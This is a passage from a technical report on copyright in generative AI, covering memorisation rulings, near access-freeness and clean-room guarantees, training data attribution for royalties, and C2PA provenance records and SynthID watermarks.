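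Commercial services can reproduce long passages too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that four models released in 2025 produced near-verbatim text from the same *Harry Potter* book. The longest unbroken block ranged from 821 words for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 9,070 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In November 2025, a regional court in Munich held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that song lyrics memorised in a model are copies. The same court applied this reasoning to music in its July 2026 ruling against Suno. n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) lists "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5" among the songs in dispute. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still contains the work. The court found separate infringements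 in the training, the model itself, the offering of the model to the public and the outputs. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages. A British court had taken the opposite view of what a model contains in Getty's case against Stability AI. The Munich court is a court of first instance, so higher courts may still disagree with it.

### Near access-freeness

Copyright allows one work to resemble another by coincidence. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, therefore compare a model with one that never had access to the work in question. A model is near access-free if, for every protected work, it is not much likelier to produce any given output than a model trained without that work. In symbols, for every protected work *C*, prompt *x* and output *y*,

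*p*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2<sup>*k*</sup> · safe<sub>C</sub>(*y* | *x*)

where safe<sub>C</sub> is a model trained without *C*. If *k* is 0, the real model is never likelier than the safe one to produce any output, and each increase of 1 doubles the limit. The same limit applies to the combined probability of all outputs that are too similar to *C*. If the safe model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing one of these and *k* is 10, the real model's chance is at most 1,024 in a trillion, or about one in a billion.

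Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be far too expensive. Vyas and colleagues need only two:

1. The developer splits the training data into halves so that each protected work is in only one of them.
2. The developer trains one model on each half, *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub>. For any protected work, one of the two never had access to it and can serve as the safe model.
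3. The final model gives each output the smaller of its two probabilities, scaled up so that they add to one:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = min{*q*<sub>1</sub>(*y* | *x*), *q*<sub>2</sub>(*y* | *x*)} / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) is the sum of the smaller probabilities over all possible outputs.

Suppose that for some prompt the first model recites novel A half the time and the second recites novel B half the time, but they otherwise agree:

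| Output | First model | Second model | Smaller of the two | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Novel B | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| New story 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| New story 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Each half-model copies a novel half the time, but the final model never does.

The size of *k* depends on how much the two models disagree, which the total variation distance measures:

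*d* = ½ Σ<sub>y</sub> |*q*<sub>1</sub>(*y* | *x*) − *q*<sub>2</sub>(*y* | *x*)|

This is 0 if the models are identical and 1 if they have no output in common. The smaller of two numbers equals half their sum minus half the difference between them. Adding this up over all outputs gives 1 for the first part and *d* for the second, so *Z* = 1 − *d*. The smaller probability never exceeds either model's own, so the final probability is at most *q*<sub>1</sub>/(1 − *d*) and at most *q*<sub>2</sub>/(1 − *d*). Setting 2<sup>*k*</sup> equal to 1/(1 − *d*) gives

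*k* = −log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *d*)

In the table, *d* is ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, so *k* is 1 and no output can be more than twice as likely as it is under either half-model. The two new stories reach that limit.

No computer can add up the smaller probabilities over every possible picture. For practical use, Vyas and colleagues proposed generating outputs from an ordinary model and discarding any that it is much more likely to produce than the safe models are. They tested this on a small image model after duplicating two pictures until they made up about 2% of the training data. The ordinary model often reproduced those two pictures. The protected version discarded 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 samples copied either picture.

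The proven *k* was about 501, so the real model could be up to 2<sup>501</sup> times as likely as a safe model to produce a given picture. The researchers estimated that a safe model would produce any particular picture exactly with a probability of around 2<sup>−7680</sup>, so the real model's probability would still be below 2<sup>−7000</sup>. This estimate covers only exact copies. A safe model is much more likely to produce a near copy by chance, and a court may object to that too.

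### Duplicates, large numbers and the legal test

The construction fails if the same novel is in both halves of the data, because both models may then reproduce it, and the smaller of their two probabilities will also be high. If a work appears in up to *m* training items, the developer can split the data into *m* + 1 parts, so that at least one part lacks it. For a picture that appears 1,000 times, this means training 1,001 models, each on about a thousandth of the data.

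Removing exact duplicates is not enough either. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, give the example of Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince, from which Andy Warhol made a series of 16 works. A "safe" model, trained without access to the photograph, could still reproduce what Goldsmith owns if it was trained on Warhol's series.

The limit also applies to each output separately, so small probabilities add up. Suppose a safe model has a one-in-a-million chance of copying a certain picture and *k* is 1. A service that generates 10 million images a day could then copy that picture 20 times a day on average without breaking the limit, and the same is true of every other protected picture.

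The legal objection is that courts do not look at distance from a safe model. Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that such guarantees are too lenient in cases like Goldsmith's and too strict in others. Copyright lets people use the ideas and facts in a work, quote it briefly and sometimes parody it. 2 Live Crew's rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" took much of the original, and the US Supreme Court still accepted that a parody can be fair use. A model without access to the original song would be very unlikely to write that parody, so a small *k* would rule it out.

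Near access-freeness limits only what a model outputs. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a model could contain its entire training set and still meet the definition. In the example with two novels, the finished system never recites either one, but it includes two models, each of which has memorised one of the novels. Under the reasoning in the Munich rulings, the developer would still be storing copies.

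### A near access-free model that copies

Cohen (2025) proved in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that near access-freeness does not prevent even word-for-word copying. His first counterexample is a training method that adds an index to an ordinary model. The index lists every training work by its ideas, which copyright does not protect. If a prompt matches a work's ideas, the model returns that work. A request for rhyming advice about going out into life might return Dr Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*, although the prompt contains none of the book's wording.

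Suppose the developer splits the data as before and the book is in the first half. For this prompt, the first model returns the book with certainty. The second model was not trained on the book, but it gives every possible text some tiny probability, say 10<sup>−30</sup> for the book. The smaller of the two probabilities is therefore 10<sup>−30</sup> for the book and zero for everything else, since the first model never returns anything else. When these values are scaled up to add to one, the book's probability becomes 100%. The formula for *k* is still correct, but *d* is almost 1 and *k* is about 100, so the limit allows the copying.

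Cohen's second counterexample shows that requiring the same small *k* for every prompt isn't enough to prevent copying. In it, the safe model answers every prompt with a random 0 or 1, and the real model answers prompt number *j* with the *j*th binary digit of its training data. The real model gives that digit with certainty and the safe model gives it half the time, so *k* is 1. But a user who asks for every digit will have the whole training set.

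Nobody would build either model, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may give useful protection in practice. But he also cites an experiment in which Li, Shen and Kawaguchi tested a protection of this type on real image models. The chance of obtaining a near copy of a target image rose from 0.4% on one try to 13.6% over many tries. Their version of the protection differed somewhat from the original, so the result is strong evidence of a weakness but not proof.

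### The clean-room definition

Cohen's replacement starts from the user. No useful model can stop somebody who is determined to copy, so he asks for a guarantee that protects people who aren't trying to. The name comes from reverse engineering, where a "clean room" team builds a compatible product from a description of what the original does, without access to the original itself. The definition has three parts:

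1. For a protected work *c*, remove *c* and everything derived from it from the training data, and consider the model that the developer would have trained on the rest.
2. A user is *β*-blameless if, for every such *c*, their chance of using that model to produce something substantially similar to *c*, or to any protected work that the original data did not draw on, is at most *β*.
3. A training method is (*κ*, *β*)-clean if every *β*-blameless user has at most a *κ* chance of copying any protected work with the real model.

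These probabilities cover all of a user's interactions with the model, over any number of prompts, so they include small leaks that add up. The method with an index fails the test because it makes careful users copy books they have never read.

Cohen proved that developers can meet the definition with differential privacy, a technique first designed to protect personal data. A training method *A* is differentially private if, for any two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ by one work and any set *S* of possible models,

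Pr[*A*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> · Pr[*A*(*D′*) in *S*] + *δ*

where *ε* limits how much one work can matter and *δ* is a small allowance for failure. This resembles near access-freeness but restricts the model itself and not only its outputs, so it holds however often people use the model. Developers usually achieve it by adding random noise during training, which tends to lower quality. Near access-freeness needs no such noise. Differential privacy is also stricter than copyright requires, since it prevents a model from revealing even a small fact about one item. That matters if the item is a medical record, but copyright does not protect facts.

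Cohen's theorem also requires "golden" data, in which no more than one item derives from any protected work. The guaranteed limit is then

*κ* = (*e*<sup>*ε*</sup>*N* + 1)*β* + *Nδ*

where *N* is the number of protected works that the data draws on. With *ε* = 5, *N* = 200,000 and a negligible *δ*, the formula multiplies *β* by about 30 million. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a *β* of one in a million or one in a billion. At one in a billion, the risk of copying is at most 3%. At one in a million, the formula gives 30, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. Cohen thinks the factor *N* is far too pessimistic, since a photorealistic bird will never resemble the Cat in the Hat, but he has not proved a better limit.

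Golden data is also hard to assemble. Cohen considers tens of thousands of items feasible but expensive, and calls a collection large enough to train a general model "hopeless". A golden collection could contain only one picture derived from a given Batman comic. No one, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. He therefore suggests a simpler rule, under which the developer pays for an infringement if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts for both sides could examine that data.

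Meeting this definition would not confine the hypothetical video service to its licence. Someone who asks for Batman by name is not blameless, so a service that draws him on request could still meet the definition.

### Staying close to an openly licensed model

Training two large models on separate halves of the data is expensive, and the developer may already have a finished model. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, leave that model unchanged and pair it with a much smaller one trained only on openly licensed text, which serves as the safe model for every protected work at once. The method acts each time the system chooses a token:

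1. Both models give their probabilities for the next token.
2. The system looks for probabilities as close as possible to the strong model's that differ from the safe model's by no more than a set allowance. The solution has the form

*p* ∝ *p*<sub>safe</sub><sup>*a*</sup> · *p*<sub>strong</sub><sup>1−*a*</sup>

where *a* is between 0 and 1 and increases when the allowance is tight. If the strong model gives a memorised word 99% and an alternative 1%, and the safe model gives the reverse, then *a* = ½ makes both equally likely.

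3. The system carries any unused allowance forward. It also starts with less if the prompt itself looks like memorised text, because copying usually begins early in a response.

The researchers tested six pairs of models by giving them openings from 16 copyrighted novels. They scored each method by the share of the gap in copying between the strong and safe models it closed. If the strong model scored 40 for copying and the safe one 4, closing 75% of the gap would bring the score down to 13. The table compares methods for Llama 3.1 70B paired with a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters, at settings that closed at least 75% of the gap. Accuracy is the share of claims in generated biographies that web sources supported, and another language model scored fluency out of 5. CP-Fuse and TokenSwap are earlier two-model methods from 2025.

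| Method | Accuracy | Fluency | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.0 | – |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.2 | 1.3× |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.8 | 1.3× |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.0 | 1.1× |

He and colleagues describe the quality as close to that of the unprotected model. A larger safe model, with seven billion parameters, already scored 4.1 for fluency on its own but only 0.16 for accuracy, so the strong model mainly contributed facts, which copyright does not protect. Simply instructing a model not to reproduce copyrighted text hardly reduced copying.

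The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. The main version limits the average difference between the two models, so an individual output can exceed the limit. A worst-case version did better on fluency but worse on accuracy. The allowance also grows with the length of the text. If the safe model gives each correct token of a passage a one-in-eight chance, reciting the passage uses three bits per token, so an allowance of more than three bits per token permits a complete copy. The experiments used allowances from 0.1 to 20. At the upper end, the evidence of protection comes from the measurements, not the proof. The proof also assumes that the safe model contains nothing protected, which openly licensed training data does not guarantee.

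He and colleagues suggest that a company could use a model trained on its own licensed material as the safe model. This would be closer to an allow-list than any block-list of names is. But the guarantee limits only how far the strong model departs from the safe one, so if a safe image model can draw Batman from a description of his cape and mask, the strong model may draw him too.

### A style spread over thousands of works

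In the definition of near access-freeness, *C* is a single work. Vyas and colleagues chose this because copyright does not protect a style. The hypothetical licence, however, protects the styles of living painters.

Suppose the training data contains 2,000 pictures by one such painter. The safe model for any one of them has still learned from the other 1,999, so it imitates the painter almost as well as the real model does. The real model could therefore have a *k* close to 0 and still produce a convincing imitation every time a user asks. The same problem arises with a fictional character or setting that appears in many separate works, since a model trained without one Batman comic has still learned from all the others.

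A developer could instead treat the painter's 2,000 pictures as one work and put them all in the same half of the data. When a user asks for that style, the two models' output probabilities will then differ greatly. If *d* is 0.999, *k* is about 10 and the limit allows a thousandfold increase. However, the final model would usually lose much of the style, because it tends to produce outputs that are likely under both models.

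The same idea could in principle enforce a whole licence. The developer would put licensed and generic material in both halves of the training data, and all of any other owner's material in only one. Stitch would still appear in the output because both models would have trained on pictures of him, and Batman would mostly disappear. But the developer would first have to find every picture that shows Batman, and could then simply leave those pictures out of the training data.

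## Tracing an output back to training works

Near access-freeness compares a model with one that never had access to a particular work. Training data attribution uses a similar comparison to estimate how much particular training works influenced a single output after the model has produced it. If a service could do this reliably, it could test the origin claim, pay the people whose works contributed, and perhaps block outputs influenced too heavily by unlicensed works.

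### Influence, similarity and citation

A training picture influenced a generator's output if a model trained without that picture would have drawn something different. This definition is counterfactual because nobody has trained that other model. In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) apply it to sets of pictures. They count a set as influential if a model retrained from scratch without it can no longer reproduce the output.

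Style scores such as CSD measure similarity, which is different from influence. A training picture may closely resemble the output but have had no effect on it, because the model learned the same things from other pictures. A photograph of a lake may have taught the model how water reflects light, even if it looks nothing like a generated harbour. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings for music that similarity and influence agree on the most influential recordings but match poorly on average. Some recordings that resembled an output even had negative influence, meaning the model would have fitted that output better without them.

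A system that looks up reference works while it generates can list the works it retrieved as citations, and the list is easy to check. But it leaves out whatever the model had already learned in training. One proposal for music services would credit the reference songs that users choose, but not the recordings from which the model learned what a drum sounds like.

### Retraining, gradients and unlearning

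The direct way to measure influence is leave-one-out retraining. Let *L*(*y*, *θ*) be the loss of a model with parameters *θ* on an output *y*. For an image generator, this is how badly the model predicts the noise in noisy copies of *y*. If retraining without a work *z* gives the parameters *θ*<sub>−z</sub>, the influence of *z* is

*I*(*z*) = *L*(*y*, *θ*<sub>−z</sub>) − *L*(*y*, *θ*)

A positive value means the model represents the output less well without *z*. A developer with 100 million training pictures would have to train another 100 million models to score them all. Even then the results could be unclear, because two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models, and this difference can be larger than the effect of one picture.

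Researchers therefore use retraining mainly to check methods that need less computation. In a leave-*K*-out test, they remove the *K* works that a method ranks highest, retrain the model, and try to generate the same image from the same starting noise. Diffusion models trained separately on almost the same data usually produce almost the same image from the same noise. If the image changes much more than it does after removing works at random, the method has found works that influenced the image.

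Influence functions replace retraining with an approximation. They use the gradient ∇*L*, a list of how much the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. With *N* training works,

*I*(*z*) ≈ (1/*N*) ∇*L*(*y*)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*)

where *H*, the Hessian, describes how the gradient of the training loss changes as the parameters move. For a model with one parameter, an *H* of 2, 100 training works and gradients of 3 and 4, the estimate is (3 × 4)/(2 × 100) = 0.06. If the two gradients had opposite signs, the influence would be negative. The approximation assumes that removing one work moves the parameters only a little. For a model with a billion parameters, *H* has a billion billion entries, so practical versions simplify it heavily.

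Wang and colleagues turned the problem round in a method called attribution by unlearning:

1. The developer treats the generated image *y* as if it had been a training picture and changes the model to forget it:

*θ′* = *θ* + (*α*/*N*) *F*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*y*, *θ*)

Here *α* sets the step size, and *F*, the Fisher information matrix, keeps parameters that matter for the rest of the training data from changing too much.

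2. The software measures how much worse the changed model represents each training work:

*τ*(*z*) = *L*(*z*, *θ′*) − *L*(*z*, *θ*)

3. It ranks the works with the largest increases as the most influential.

This takes one round of unlearning for each output instead of one for each training work. Reversing the roles makes sense because, for a small step, *τ*(*z*) is approximately

(*α*/*N*) ∇*L*(*z*)<sup>T</sup> *F*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*y*)

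This expression has the same form as the influence function, with *F* in place of *H*, and swapping *y* and *z* does not change it. Forgetting the output therefore damages the same training works whose removal would damage the output, at least while the changes are small.

### From hours to milliseconds

Attribution by unlearning is still slow, because the software has to run every training work through the changed model. With about 100,000 training images, attribution took 2.28 hours per generated image. Image services typically charge users 5 to 10 cents per image.

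Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, trained an embedding to predict the slow method's rankings. They generated 5,000 images and used an improved version of the slow method to rank the 10,000 training pictures that looked most like each one. The embedding places influential pictures close to the output, so a quick search for neighbours can find them.

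They then ran leave-*K*-out tests on 110 images. The table shows how much, in thousandths, the loss on an image rose after retraining without the top-ranked pictures. Higher figures mean better attribution.

| Method | Time per image | Top 500 removed | Top 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary image similarity (DINO) | 11.6 ms | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| Influence functions (D-TRAK) | 46.7 s | 5.4 | 9.6 |
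| Improved unlearning | 2.28 h | 5.8 | 10.7 |
| Fast embedding | 18.7 ms | 5.3 | 9.4 |

The fast embedding kept about 76% of the slow method's advantage over random choice in the first test and 81% in the second, and it was about 440,000 times faster. Ordinary similarity kept 54% and 63%, so visual resemblance alone is a fair guide to influence, but a worse one than the fast embedding.

Wang and colleagues also applied the method to Stable Diffusion, using 400 million web pictures. Retraining a model of that size was too expensive, so this test shows only that the embedding can predict the slow method's rankings, not that the rankings are right. The embedding also captures only the order of the works, so it cannot show whether the first picture on the list contributed half of the output or a millionth of it.

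### Rankings that disagree

Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from attribution by unlearning. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, they compared it with their own method, MUCS, on three collections of small images. They took 20 generated images at a time, removed the 2% of training data that a method ranked highest for each (up to 40% in all) and retrained the model. A method's score was how often its removals changed an image more than random removals did, so 50% is chance. Attribution by unlearning scored between 51% and 55%, the best earlier method on each collection between 72% and 79%, and MUCS between 76% and 90%.

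MUCS also makes the model forget the generated image, but it measures the damage differently. If the loss on a training work is *L*<sub>1</sub> before unlearning and *L*<sub>2</sub> afterwards, its score is the average of

(*L*<sub>2</sub> − *L*<sub>1</sub>) / (*L*<sub>2</sub> + *L*<sub>1</sub>)

over many samples of noise. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.33, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores only 0.09, so works that the model always represented badly no longer dominate the list. MUCS also uses exactly the same noise for both measurements, because a change of noise can alter the loss more than the unlearning does. Performance fell by 19% without this precaution.

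The poor scores for attribution by unlearning may partly reflect how Serrà and colleagues rebuilt it. In their version, the top-ranked lists for different images overlapped by 26% to 40%, compared with 2% for random lists, so it often listed the same training images regardless of which output was being traced. In both studies, the team that ran the test had also developed the method that scored best.

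The methods' rankings overlap little, which is the more troubling result for payments. On a collection of artworks, almost no two methods shared more than 35% of their top-ranked works. Payments based on two methods could therefore go to mostly different artists, even if both methods beat chance.

### A thousand near-identical pictures

Serrà and colleagues also found that a model retrained without a random 40% of its data generated images strikingly similar to the original ones. Most outputs evidently don't depend on most individual works, because the model can learn the same things from other works. This is a problem for any scheme that bases payment on the influence of individual works.

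Suppose a training set contains 1,000 nearly identical pictures in one painter's style, and the model needs at least 200 of them to imitate the style, roughly the imitation threshold that Verma and colleagues estimated. When a user asks for a picture in that style, the result counts as 1 if the model can imitate the style and 0 if it cannot. Removing any one picture leaves 999, so the model still succeeds and that picture's influence is 1 − 1 = 0. Removing all 1,000 makes it fail, so their combined influence is 1 − 0 = 1, even though each picture's individual influence is 0.

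Now suppose the service sets aside $1 for the output and divides it in proportion to positive influence:

pay(*z*) = $1 × max(*I*(*z*), 0) / Σ<sub>j</sub> max(*I*(*j*), 0)

One photograph of a lighthouse, unlike anything else in the training set, also contributed a small detail and has an influence score of 0.01. No other work scores above zero, so the photograph's owner receives the whole dollar and the painter receives nothing.

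Some practical methods would give each of the painter's pictures a positive score, because the pictures' gradients point in nearly the same direction as the output's. The painter would get paid, but the scores would not measure how removing each picture would change the output.

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, offers a more principled answer. It averages a work's contribution over every order in which the developer could have added the works to the training set. In this example, the 200th of the painter's pictures to be added contributes the whole point. Each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the 200th, so each is credited with 1/1,000 of the point. The painter would receive about 99 cents and the photographer about one cent. But an exact calculation normally requires a separate model for every possible subset of the works, and 1,000 works have 2<sup>1000</sup> subsets, so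 researchers can only estimate the value from a sample.

### Attribution to whole styles

A developer can also score the painter's pictures as one group. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, define the influence of group *k* on an output *y* as

*G*<sub>k</sub> = *E*(*y*; full model) − *E*(*y*; model without group *k*)

where *E* is a lower limit, which software can calculate, on the logarithm of the probability that a model gives *y*. To avoid retraining for every group, GUDA unlearns each group from the full model once, in advance. As in concept erasure with a substitute, it trains the model to answer a prompt for the unwanted style as the original model would answer one for the same subject in another style.

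The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 60 artistic styles and, as a standard for comparison, trained 16 more versions, each without one of the styles. For 320 generated images, they tested how often each attribution method picked the same most influential style as the retraining did. GUDA matched the retraining result 45.6% of the time, ordinary image similarity 33.8%, and attribution by unlearning 4.7%, slightly below the 6.25% expected from guessing. Attribution by unlearning was so slow that the researchers used only 20 of the 400 pictures in each style, which may have lowered its score.

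On an easier test with ten kinds of object, GUDA agreed with retraining 72.7% of the time. The best method based on scores for individual pictures reached 71.6%, so treating the pictures as a group improved agreement only slightly on this test. GUDA was much faster than full retraining, taking about two hours instead of 208.

GUDA is the best of these methods for styles, but it still picked the wrong style for more than half of the images. The standard is also incomplete because every retrained version started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had already learned from a huge collection of web pictures. Leaving Cubist pictures out of the later training therefore doesn't show what the model would draw if it had never seen Cubism.

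Group scores also depend on how the works are grouped. If two agencies each own 500 of the painter's 1,000 pictures, removing either agency's share leaves 500, which is enough, so both agencies score zero. If one owns 900 and the other 100, the larger agency gets all the credit, because removing its pictures leaves too few. Murata and colleagues warn that group scores need not add up to a meaningful total. Group scoring also relies on every work belonging to exactly one group, but a painting of Batman by a living artist belongs to at least two.

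### Dividing music royalties

Han and colleagues report that authors' societies in the European Union have proposed paying authors when their works influence an AI output. Researchers have suggested dividing royalties by attribution score. Sony has an interest in such payments because it owns a record label. Its AI laboratory developed MUCS and helped develop GUDA, and Serrà's team names music royalties as a possible use.

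Han and colleagues examined what such royalties would pay for. They fine-tuned four music generators on 30,000 ten-second segments from 10,000 openly licensed tracks, generated 480 pieces from each and scored every segment's influence on every piece. They then split each score into three parts:

score = global + group + specific

The global part is a segment's average score over all the generated pieces. The group part is its average score for a cluster of related pieces minus the global part, and the specific part is what remains of each score. Suppose a segment scores 6 and 4 for two pieces in one cluster, and 2 and 0 for two pieces in another. Its global part is 3, and its group part is +2 for the first cluster and −2 for the second, so the score of 6 breaks down into 3 + 2 + 1. A royalty based on the raw scores would include payment for the global part, whatever anyone generated.

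Depending on the model and the attribution method, the global part accounted for between 1.4% and 65% of the variation in the scores, compared with 0.2% by chance. At least some of it reflected real influence, because models retrained without the 3,000 segments with the highest global scores fitted the generated pieces worse than models retrained after a random removal. A segment that helps with everything may well deserve payment, but a general fee for training would suit it better than a royalty on each song.

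Paying only for the specific part is also difficult because that part depends on how the service groups the songs. When the researchers replaced genre groups with clusters based on the model's attribution scores, 20% to 57% of the 50 highest-scoring segments for a piece changed, depending on the method and model. The clusters did not match genres or simple sound features, and nobody knows what they represent.

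Some attribution methods give training works nearly the same scores whatever the output is. *ARIA* (Han, Panahi and Tatar, 2026) tested for this by measuring the correlation between a method's scores for different pieces of music. A correlation near 1 means the method produces almost the same list every time. At one stage of a music generator, two methods had correlations of 0.99 and two others about 0.05. Royalties based on the first two would go to nearly the same tracks for every song. On a smaller piano model, where retraining results were available, this check ranked four methods in the same order of quality as retraining did. Four methods is a small sample, but the check takes little compute and needs no retraining.

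A single score also doesn't show what a recording contributed. The same score could reflect a borrowed tune or the sound of a snare drum, whereas courts compare melody, harmony and rhythm separately. Similarity searches do not solve this, because each audio embedding emphasises different features. Of the three embeddings Han and colleagues tested, one tracked timbre and harmony closely and another tracked no single feature strongly, so the choice of embedding would partly determine who gets paid.

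### Blocking outputs by influence

A service could try to enforce a licence by blocking every output whose influence comes mainly from unlicensed works. It would calculate the unlicensed share

*u*(*y*) = Σ<sub>unlicensed z</sub> max(*τ*(*z*), 0) / Σ<sub>all z</sub> max(*τ*(*z*), 0)

and block the output if *u* exceeded a threshold. "Mainly" suggests 50%. Suppose someone obtains a clip of Batman on a rooftop, and 300 unlicensed pictures of Batman account for 8% of the total influence. The other 92% comes from licensed pictures of capes, roofs and night skies, so the clip passes.

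A 5% threshold would stop it. But suppose the training set also contains thousands of unlicensed street photographs that help the model with almost everything, so that every output has an unlicensed share of at least 6%. The service would block Stitch on his surfboard too. It could subtract the influence common to all outputs, as in the music experiment, but the result would depend on how it grouped the outputs.

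These percentages are invented, and current methods cannot supply real ones. A leave-*K*-out test shows whether the top-ranked works matter, but not whether a score of 8% means 8% of the influence. Speed is also a problem. The fast embedding takes 18.7 milliseconds per image, so about three graphics cards could process 10 million images a day if the training set were as small as the one in the test. However, it only ranks works. GUDA estimates amounts but needs about one second per image for every group. With 10,000 rights holders as groups, that is nearly three hours per image.

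Perfect measurements of influence would still not enforce the hypothetical video licence, because they would trace where a clip came from, while the licence limits what it may show. A prohibited clip of Batman could pass the rule with an unlicensed share of zero if the model learned him from licensed photographs of people in costume, and the rule could block a permitted clip of Stitch if the model learned him from unlicensed pictures. The rule might be more useful as a stopgap between the end of a catalogue's licence and the training of a replacement model.

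### Works missing from the list

These methods require the model's parameters and the full training set, and usually only the developer has both. A record label could give the developer its recordings to score, but it would have to trust the developer's calculation. A high score would not prove that the model was trained on a recording, because the formula for *τ* can be applied to any work, including one outside the training set. A separate technique, membership inference, tries to determine whether a work was in the training data.

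An incomplete list is harder to notice. Suppose a developer discloses 9,000 albums and conceals another 1,000, and a generated song owes most of its sound to the concealed ones. The shares of the disclosed albums will still add up to 100%, because the calculation divides each album's score by the total for the disclosed albums. If one of them contains a cover of a concealed song, the cover may well rank first. A work can rank first because it shaped the output or merely because it is closer to the output than the other works on the list.

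Even a complete list of the training works that influenced an output may omit earlier works that influenced it indirectly. Universal and Sony allege that Suno trained v6 on songs generated by its older models, which Suno denies. If they are right, attribution over v6's training data would identify the generated songs but not the recordings used to train the older models. Tracing the influence to those recordings would require a second round of attribution, using the older models and all their training data.

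## Watermarks, provenance records and closed platforms

Tracing an output to the service that made it is much easier than tracing it to the works the model was trained on, because the service can label each file as it creates it. It can attach a provenance record, which is signed data on the file's origin and edits. It can also hide a watermark in the picture or sound itself, as a signal that a detector can find later. Laws in the European Union and California now require some form of marking. These labels can show which tool made a file, but not whether its content is within a licence or whether the developer had permission to use the training data.

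### What a signed record contains

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, publishes an open standard for provenance records. Suppose the hypothetical video service follows it. A user asks for the brooding vigilante in a mask with pointed ears, the clip plainly shows Batman, and the output filter misses him. The service then signs the clip as usual:

1. The software writes a set of statements about the file, called assertions. One gives the date and the tool, and another records that a generative AI system created the clip.
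2. The software calculates a cryptographic hash of the clip, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters even one pixel. The hash goes into the record and binds it to this particular file.
3. The software lists the assertions, each with a hash of its own, in a document called a claim. It signs the claim with a private key that only the service holds, as C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification describes.
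4. If the clip was based on other files, such as a picture the user uploaded, the record lists them as ingredients, along with any provenance records they already had. A much-edited clip can therefore carry a kind of family tree.

To check the clip, a viewer's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record, then tests the signature with the service's public key. If someone changed "generative AI" to "camera", that assertion's hash would no longer match the claim, and rewriting the claim to match the new hash would invalidate the signature.

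A certificate links the key to the company that uses it. These certificates use the same technology as secure websites, with recognised authorities vouching for the holders of keys (C2PA, 2025). Software can check the certificate against C2PA's own trust list.

### A correctly signed picture of Batman

The Batman clip passes all these checks because the service did make it with AI on the stated date and nobody has changed it since, but it is still outside the licence. C2PA acknowledges that its records do not establish whether the statements in them are true. A valid record shows only that the statements are properly formed, unaltered and signed by someone on a trusted list.

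The standard lets signers add their own statements, so the service could add "this clip is within our licence". The signature would prove that the service made the statement, but the service would have based it on the same filter that missed Batman.

The record does not describe the millions of works in the model's training data either. Its ingredients are the files that went into this clip. It can still help with one part of the origin claim, because if a user uploads a frame from a film, as Alcon alleges somebody did in its case against Tesla, the record can list that frame as an ingredient. But the record usually leaves out the file itself, so later viewers cannot recheck it and have to trust the software's check from when the user added it.

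Provenance records also often disappear by accident and are trivial to remove on purpose, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025). If someone crops a clip in a program that doesn't support the C2PA standard, the old record may stay attached but no longer match the file. C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record online and put an invisible watermark in the file that leads back to it, so recovering the record depends on how well the watermark survives.

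### How SynthID hides and finds a mark

SynthID is Google's family of watermarks for text, images, audio and video. By October 2025, Google had used the image version on more than ten billion images and video frames. The system adds the mark after the generator has finished, so one watermark works with any image model. It uses two networks, which the developers train together:

1. The encoder *f* makes small changes to a picture *x*, giving the marked picture *f*(*x*).
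2. The training software applies a random edit *τ*, such as cropping, compression or a colour change, to both marked and unmarked pictures.
3. The decoder *g* judges whether each edited picture contains the mark. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average of

*ℓ*(*g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*))), +1) + *ℓ*(*g*(*τ*(*x*)), −1)

where *ℓ* is the penalty for a wrong answer, +1 stands for "marked" and −1 for "unmarked". The visible difference between *x* and *f*(*x*) must also stay below a small limit, *ε*.

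4. After training, the developers choose how high the decoder's score must be before a picture counts as marked.

Raising *ε* would make the mark easier to detect but more visible. The mark can carry a payload, a string of binary digits that could identify the model or the user's account.

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs and 30 common kinds of edit. They set each system's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked pictures on average under the harshest edits. The table shows the percentage of marked pictures each system detected. WAM and VideoSeal are published watermarks from Meta.

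| Edits | SynthID-O | WAM | VideoSeal 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds, random strength | 99.98 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| All kinds, harshest strength | 99.7 | 83.4 | 76.8 |
| Several edits combined, harshest strength | 98.1 | 56.0 | 31.2 |

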